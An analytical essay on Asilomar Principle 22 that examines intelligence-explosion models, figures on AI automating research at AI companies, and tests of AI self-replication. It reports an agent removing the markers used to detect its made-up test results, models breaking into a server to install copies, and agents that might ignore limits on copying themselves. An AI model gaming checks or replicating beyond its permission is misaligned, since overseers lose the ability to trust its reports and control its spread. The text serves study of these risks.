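The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time the software doubles in quality, the same effort produces half the percentage improvement it did before.

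As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers the same computers can run. Effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

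Let s stand for λ − β, the return to effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, so the next doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes one year.

| | s = 0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
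| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for all later doublings as well | 7.7 years in total | No limit | No limit |

When s is zero, growth is steady because better software provides just enough extra effort to make up for harder problems. When s is negative, software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Good's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premise, because each machine might design a better one but take longer to do so than its predecessor did.

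The 7.7 years in the table is the limit of the sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² and so on, which is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7. Taken literally, this means that software would double in quality infinitely many times in less than eight years, which is impossible because computation has physical limits. A program that multiplies two tables of numbers has to read the numbers, and signals take time to cross a chip. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a routine that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. As more of the software approaches such limits, ideas become harder to find, and s eventually falls below zero.

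A positive s therefore doesn't by itself show that anything dramatic will happen. The outcome also depends on how many doublings remain, which nobody knows. If only three remained, the software would become eight times better in 2.6 years instead of three, and few people outside the company might notice the acceleration. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times better.

It is also unclear what A measures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gain. Efficiency gains provide more research from the same computers, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. These correspond roughly to "quantity" and "quality" in Principle 22. The paper's model treats research tasks as complements, so falling behind on one task limits the benefit of improving at the others. For example, a company could run a million extra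 copies of a system that writes excellent code and still progress slowly if its staff had to choose every experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power that process needs to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would accelerate for a while, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

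### Estimates of the returns

The main estimates come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Chan and colleagues report them as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is above 1 whenever s is above 0. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests acceleration in all three. But the 90% intervals are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data are also compatible with a slowdown in two of the three areas.

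Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so s = 0.39. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and calculate that nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

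The calculation assumes that s stays constant and that nothing else gets in the way. If the acceleration continued beyond 17 months, all the remaining doublings would have to happen within about two more months. A practical obstacle could appear much earlier, because the third doubling would take only 2.6 months, while companies currently spend three months or more on their longest training runs. They might avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but there is little evidence on how far that can go. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how such delays between rounds of research would affect an explosion.

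The value of λ is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume in their model that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and the ratio r stayed the same, s would be about 0.28. Progress would still accelerate, but less sharply, with each doubling taking 82% as long as the last.

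Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Companies were rapidly adding computing power during the years that the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, a rough substitute for the work that companies did.

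Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of algorithms on AI's capabilities, and the effect of those capabilities on research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They put the first at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the second at about 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

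Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%, but they also think it is rising. Their view is compatible with the more dramatic calculation by Chan and colleagues, which begins only after AI has taken over all the research.

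### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

The model above leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a company had a million automated researchers but no additional computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who analysed the feedback loop in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, think an explosion is possible despite this. The article by Chan and colleagues, which they co-wrote, suggests that researchers might get round a shortage by learning more from small experiments, making experiments more efficient, or finding improvements that need no experiments. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly colleagues at Epoch AI, are more sceptical. They have argued that past progress in algorithms depended heavily on growing computing power, so automating the researchers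 would not be enough. In a 2024 survey with Anson Ho, they considered whether the returns to research are high enough for runaway growth. Whitfill and Wu call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

Economists describe this kind of disagreement with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computers by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, they can do so only up to a point. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and researchers and computers start out equally important, an unlimited number of automated researchers could at most double the effective research effort, because the supply of computers would limit it.

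If the elasticity is above 1, Whitfill and Wu get the same condition for an explosion as before, that s must be positive. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any automation.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, it is probably easy to substitute for labor. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

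The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the scale of the largest models, instead of raw computing power. If a company acquires ten times as many chips, but its best model also takes ten times as much computing power to train, it has far more computing power per researcher but can run no more full-scale experiments. By this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. In economic theory, this elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

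Neither figure is very reliable. The researchers had no direct data on how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, a proportion taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch has since estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10%. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the elasticity, but if the proportion changed over time, both results could be wrong.

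The dispute is largely about how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Researchers can already make some of these predictions, but some improvements appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithmic progress in the initial stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this pattern continued, new algorithms would help a company less once it stopped adding computers. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might find other kinds.

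AI companies could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers whether doubling their staff or their computing power would help more. Until companies publish such results, a shortage of computing power is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but it isn't enough to rule one out.

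### Ramana Kumar on permitting only safe changes

In his FLI interview, Kumar considered one natural way to apply Principle 22, which is to let AI systems make harmless improvements and forbid the rest. For example, a developer might permit ordinary software updates or more memory, but not changes to the system's goals. He thought that deciding which changes are safe would require such a deep understanding of self-improvement that anyone who had it could probably solve the full problem.

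Adding memory to a system illustrates his reasoning. The change looks harmless and doesn't alter the system's goals, but it might let the system make longer plans or run more copies of itself. Before approving it, a developer would need to know what the system could do with the extra memory, including what further changes it might then make. The reliability of a list of permitted changes therefore depends on how well the developer can predict all of their consequences.

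This is a strong objection to any claim that a list guarantees safety, but a weaker one to using a list as one precaution among several. A hospital can lock up certain drugs without a complete theory of medicine, and a developer can forbid a system to edit its own monitoring software without understanding every other possible change. Kumar also rejected a complete ban on self-improvement, but mainly because he wanted the benefits of systems that can build more capable successors. Someone who wanted those benefits less could reasonably choose the ban.

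Such successors may be too capable for any person to check directly, which is a problem for people who do want them. In FLI's *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider had the same worry about a superintelligent machine that can "constantly rewrite its own code". Kumar hoped the existing system, which he called the parent, could do part of the checking before it created its successor, the child.

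*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) explains why this is hard. Suppose the parent acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and the child will follow the same rule. The parent must then show that whatever the child proves safe really is safe. But the child probably reasons in much the same way as the parent, so the parent is in effect trying to prove that its own reasoning can be trusted. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle, because no consistent and sufficiently powerful system of proof can prove its own consistency. Kumar's team tried a partial solution, in which the parent proves an action safe for some unspecified number of further steps rather than forever. Even in a toy world, checking the details by computer took a great deal of work.

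The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if people have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals they can't verify, then an AI system has reason to fear its own improved successor and might decide not to build one. This offers some reassurance about systems that act on their own initiative, but much less about a company that orders its models to build better ones.

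In practice, developers test new versions instead of proving them safe. The Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design, would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after it, uses test scores instead of proofs. When its developers tried to stop the agent from making up results for tests it had never run, one version achieved a high score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results.

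## How far AI now speeds up AI research

By 2026 the leading AI companies were publishing figures on how much their own models contribute to building the next ones. People often cite these figures as signs that the process in Principle 22 has begun, but in doing so they conflate three claims: that AI does a large share of the research work, that it makes research faster, and that each gain in speed brings the next one sooner. Calculators do nearly all the arithmetic in an engineering office, but they do not help engineers finish bridges many times faster, and finishing bridges faster would not produce better calculators. The runaway growth that worried the drafters requires the third claim to be true.

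### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic traced more than 80% of the lines added to its production code in May 2026 to Claude, its family of models, according to its June post *When AI builds itself*. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary code-generating software.

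The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much research it does, since one line that fixes a failing training run may be worth more than a thousand lines that draw charts. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype index of research automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

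Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to derive these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. These models might overrate Claude's work. If that bias stayed constant, it would distort the level more than the rise, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is hard to dismiss. But as staff used Claude more, they may also have changed how they write about its work, which could exaggerate the trend. An outside group could resolve much of this uncertainty by rating a random sample of the same records.

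OpenAI used a different measure. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the target by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

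In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. This is the most quoted figure from that announcement. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who starts four agents on the same problem and throws away three of the answers adds as much to the total as one who uses all four answers.

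OpenAI's other data show that its agents write research code, monitor training runs and solve technical problems. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. High-level planning remains a minimal part of the agents' output. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and it counts only sessions that needed no correction. But Claude judged those results, and the two companies sorted tasks differently, so the figures do not show which company's agents are more independent.

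There is therefore good evidence that AI does much of the coding and routine experimental work at both companies, but little sign yet that it chooses what to study.

### How much faster the research gets

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 produced code that ran about 3 times as fast as the original on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

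This is an impressive result on a narrow task. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Even if training code did run 52 times as fast, research as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 20 running training code and 80 choosing questions, preparing data, interpreting results and checking one another's work. At that speed, the 20 days would shrink to about nine hours, but the other work would still take 80 days. The whole project would take about 80.4 days, which makes research 1.24 times as fast.

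| Share of the project spent running the code | Overall speed if the code runs 52 times as fast | Overall speed if the code takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 5 times |

To double the overall speed, coding would have to account for about 51% of the original time. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Once Claude began producing far more code, review by staff became the new bottleneck.

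Measures of whole jobs avoid part of this problem. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

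That last condition matters because people also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of work.

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In a survey of technical workers that Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR had also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's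 previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even if staff did work four times as fast, the pace of research might not double. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of staff work and 40 days of large training runs that AI does not shorten. Quadrupling the staff's speed cuts their work to 15 days and the project to 55, making research about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI likewise does not expect overall progress to keep up with measures such as the number of experiments per active experimenter. That number reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had grown too. Neither company has published a direct estimate of how much sooner its latest model arrived because of AI.

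### Research questions without a score

The training-code task has an automatic measure of success, which most research lacks. An agent can try a change, time the result and keep whatever works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a measure. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how a model that works on tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was prepared for. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

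The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both graders noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own.

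The failures came from poor judgement about what to do next. The agent working on personas planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some basic positive results. The other agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Neither agent spent half of its budget for using the model.

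The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can judge research better than they can produce it, developers could use those judgements to train the systems to do better research. But people also rejected both papers, so the experiment does not show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

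Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which might have biased them. The team also includes Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view of AI as a normal technology fits the result. But another run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the same failures. An agent's decision to stop exploring after five hours also does not depend on a grader's taste. The results do not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which the team plans to test.

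Anthropic has reported a much more favourable result. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored each method by the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. One possible explanation for the different outcomes is that agents are good at raising a score but poor at deciding when they have answered a question that has no score.

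Anthropic also tested its models on 129 research decisions where its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a wrong turn and the rest were like the second group, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 24% of the time. A company could therefore gain from using the model as an adviser, but would lose a great deal by letting it make every decision.

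How much this weakness slows AI progress depends on what kind of work produces that progress. Anthropic argues that inventions as important as the transformer are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research considerably while people still choose the questions. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. A company that had automated every experiment might still waste most of them by testing the wrong ideas, and the published figures do not measure how often experiments are wasted this way.

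### Whether each gain brings the next one sooner

AI can make research much faster without causing a runaway process. At one hypothetical company, AI cuts the time needed to double the quality of its software from 12 months to 6, and every later doubling also takes 6 months. At a second company, the first doubling takes 12 months, but each doubling shortens the next by 20%, so the following ones take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. Only the second company has the feedback that worried the drafters, yet it does not overtake the first until the ninth doubling, more than four years after the start.

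*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a formal model to compare the strength of the feedback from AI into research with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. It finds that the point at which the feedback outweighs the difficulty need not correspond to any particular level of AI ability. Growth can start to amplify itself before anyone can see an acceleration. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the industry self-amplifying when no single company is, so applying Principle 22 to each company separately could miss this.

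The clearest public sign that AI progress has sped up is the growing length of software tasks that AI can complete. Anthropic estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. Progress is faster, but this looks more like a one-time increase in speed than a continuing acceleration unless the doubling time keeps shrinking. AI's help with research is only one possible cause. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at leading companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year. They therefore define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue if computing power and human labour stopped growing.

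They conclude that by that definition it has probably not begun, because they estimate that research productivity rises by about 9% per point on Epoch's index and would need to rise by 15%. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms and research effort each grow threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold for algorithms, which covers improvements in every stage of development, not just the initial training. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how the 15% threshold would change under different growth rates; the fivefold growth in its last row is an invented figure.

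| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | about 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | about 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | about 23% |

The 9% would already be enough under the higher estimate for algorithms, but with faster growth in research effort it would fall further short than Cunningham and colleagues suggest. The 9% is itself uncertain. If AI had only doubled the productivity of Anthropic's staff rather than quadrupled it, the gain would be about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. The most reasonable reading of these numbers is that the gain is not yet enough, but the data are too poor to rule out the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, and they ask the companies to publish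 them.

They also warn that an acceleration might be narrow. Models could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, which a computer can check quickly, without improving nearly as fast at running a business or treating patients. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this commercial loop is already operating inside AI companies. It could add to an acceleration even if AI contributed little to research, although chip factories and power stations take longer to build than software.

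On this evidence, AI systems help build their successors, which loosely matches one part of what Principle 22 describes. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company did not mention this in the 81-page report that accompanied the release. People still direct the process, and nobody has shown that it is self-reinforcing.

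### Forecasts of an automated researcher

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman set this date together with the target for the research intern, which the company believes it met on time. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision. The company admits that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it will slow or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown at the same time.

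In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Someone could tell such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do the rest without help. That corresponds to AL5 across the whole process, a level that Anthropic had not recorded in any area by August 2026. The company's June post, which Clark co-wrote, is more guarded. It describes the likely future as one in which AI does most of the work while people set the direction, and treats full self-improvement as plausible but not inevitable.

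EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, published on 17 October 2026, reports that the investor Ben Horowitz named four conditions for models to build improved successors and thought that none had been met. The article still uses Anthropic's 26% figure from August.

All three forecasters have a financial interest in how people see AI, so the trends deserve more weight than the forecasters' confidence. If the share of research that Claude leads kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% around February 2028. But two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the remaining work probably includes the hardest parts, such as the judgements that agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Even at 100%, a person would still supervise each task, as AL4 requires.

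Research could accelerate sharply before it is fully automated, a possibility that METR faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking. If AI did 90% of the work in negligible time and people did the rest at their present speed, research could be up to ten times as fast while the company truthfully reported that no part of it was fully autonomous. A developer who waited for AL5 before applying the strict measures in Principle 22 could therefore apply them too late.

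## Self-replication: AI systems that copy themselves

Principle 22 also applies to AI systems that copy themselves without improving. If each copy can make more working copies, their number could grow rapidly. This is presumably why the drafters included both "quality" and "quantity". In both kinds of growth, the systems produced in one round help produce the next.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of a self-replicating machine to John von Neumann in the late 1940s. It also attributes to the Asilomar principles a warning that self-replication and self-improvement would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity one day, but the principles contain no such prediction.

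A thousand copies of a mediocre AI programmer may not solve a problem that one copy can't, but they can do a thousand ordinary jobs at once. They are also harder to get rid of. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, they will almost certainly eliminate a single one, but a thousand copies would leave about ten survivors on average, and any of them could start copying itself again. This assumes that defenders find each copy independently, but identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a method that finds one might find them all.

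### Which kinds of copying the principle covers

The company behind a popular chatbot runs many copies of the same model at once. Its staff or ordinary software start and stop the copies on computers the company owns or rents, and the company can switch off every copy. The model takes no part in this, so it is not designed to "self-replicate".

An agent that starts further agents with its developer's permission is a harder case. Suppose a coding agent may start three helpers to work on parts of a program. If the helpers cannot start their own, the total stays at four. If every agent may start three more, the fifth generation of helpers alone has 243. The developer designed this second version to multiply, and its numbers could increase rapidly, so Principle 22, as worded, covers it even though nobody has lost control. A cap on the number of agents would prevent rapid growth and would itself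 be a control measure.

An AI agent that is allowed to copy itself can gradually exceed what it was permitted to do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to balance the workload of an AI service, and another in which an automated process keeps scaling the service down. An agent in such a test may need to start copies of itself to do its job. The copying becomes dangerous when the agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to multiply.

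Safety researchers worry mostly about systems that copy themselves to computers their developers do not control. Read literally, "designed to" excludes unintended copying but clearly includes a computer worm built to spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a worm that runs language models on the machines it infects, so its maker would not have to pay for the extra computing power. The literal reading therefore fits criminals who build worms better than it fits careless developers, even though the developers are more likely to obey the principle.

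*Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an intermediate form of self-replication, in which an agent copies its persona to another computer but keeps using a company's model over the internet. The company could stop these copies if it could identify and close the accounts they use. This would not work if the agent ran an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download.

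### How fast copies could multiply

A system that doubles in number every week grows from one copy to 1,024 in ten weeks, and to more than a million in twenty. This assumes hardware is free and unlimited. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a computer that can run a fairly small open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, 1,024 copies would cost between $172,000 and $344,000 a week. Copies that rented their own computers would have to earn that money, and their numbers would stop growing once they could not pay for another machine.

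Copies that broke into other people's computers would run for free, but the machines would have to be powerful enough, reachable and poorly protected. If there were only 500 such machines, the weekly doubling would end in the ninth week.

Defenders can also slow the growth by removing copies. The table starts with 100 copies and assumes that each week the number doubles and defenders then remove a fixed share.

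| Share removed each week | Weekly growth | Copies after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2-fold | 102,400 |
| 25% | 1.5-fold | about 5,800 |
| 40% | 1.2-fold | about 620 |
| 50% | None | 100 |
| 60% | Falls by a fifth | about 11 |

Defenders can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they remove more than half of the copies in the time the population takes to double. This gets much harder as the doubling time falls. If the copies doubled every three days, removing 60% a week would no longer be enough.

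### Tests of the separate abilities

To replicate without human help, an AI system needs at least four abilities. It has to obtain computing power, obtain the model's weights, install a working copy on the new computer, and keep that copy running with continued access to the computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025 to measure these abilities separately.

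RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of them. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will score above 50%. The result therefore shows that the model could do most of the tasks sometimes, but not reliably.

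The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The tasks include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on the new computers and keep their access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports similarly uneven results for two older models, which did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at the other tasks.

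The institute cautions that its tasks are simplified and that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A system would have to complete several stages in sequence, unnoticed. If it had one try at each of four stages and a 60% chance of success each time, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A system that could easily retry would do better, but in real conditions each failed attempt might alert somebody.

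### Tests of the whole process

In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight models could copy themselves from start to finish. They told each model to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device" and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a "red line".

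That conclusion is much too strong. The system started in the folder that contained its own program and weights, on a computer powerful enough to run two copies at once. Pan and colleagues had supplied the computing power and the weights, so the experiment mainly tested whether the system could install a copy of itself. They first saw a model copy itself between two computers on a local network, but ran the counted trials on a single machine. In one trial, a system responding to a possible technical conflict shut down the program running its own model, and so stopped itself.

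BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* also objected that the models were following orders and depended on tools the researchers had given them. Even in the most alarming scenario, in which a system copied itself before a shutdown, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and told the system to replicate. The experiment showed that a person could build such a system, but not that the model wanted to survive.

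A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), claimed to be the first to test the whole task rather than parts of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares it with RepliBench, rating the follow-up as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study showed a system that kept replicating without help while it acquired resources and avoided detection.

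Air and colleagues at the American research group Palisade Research made the task harder in May 2026. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy to answer questions. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The table also gives the rates for all runs, calculated from the researchers' counts.

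| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
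| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The first column is the better guide to ability, and its figures rose steeply within a year. But only the Qwen models in the table copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their own weights stay on their companies' computers. A copy made by Opus 4.6 would therefore continue with Qwen's 19% success rate, not Opus's 81%.

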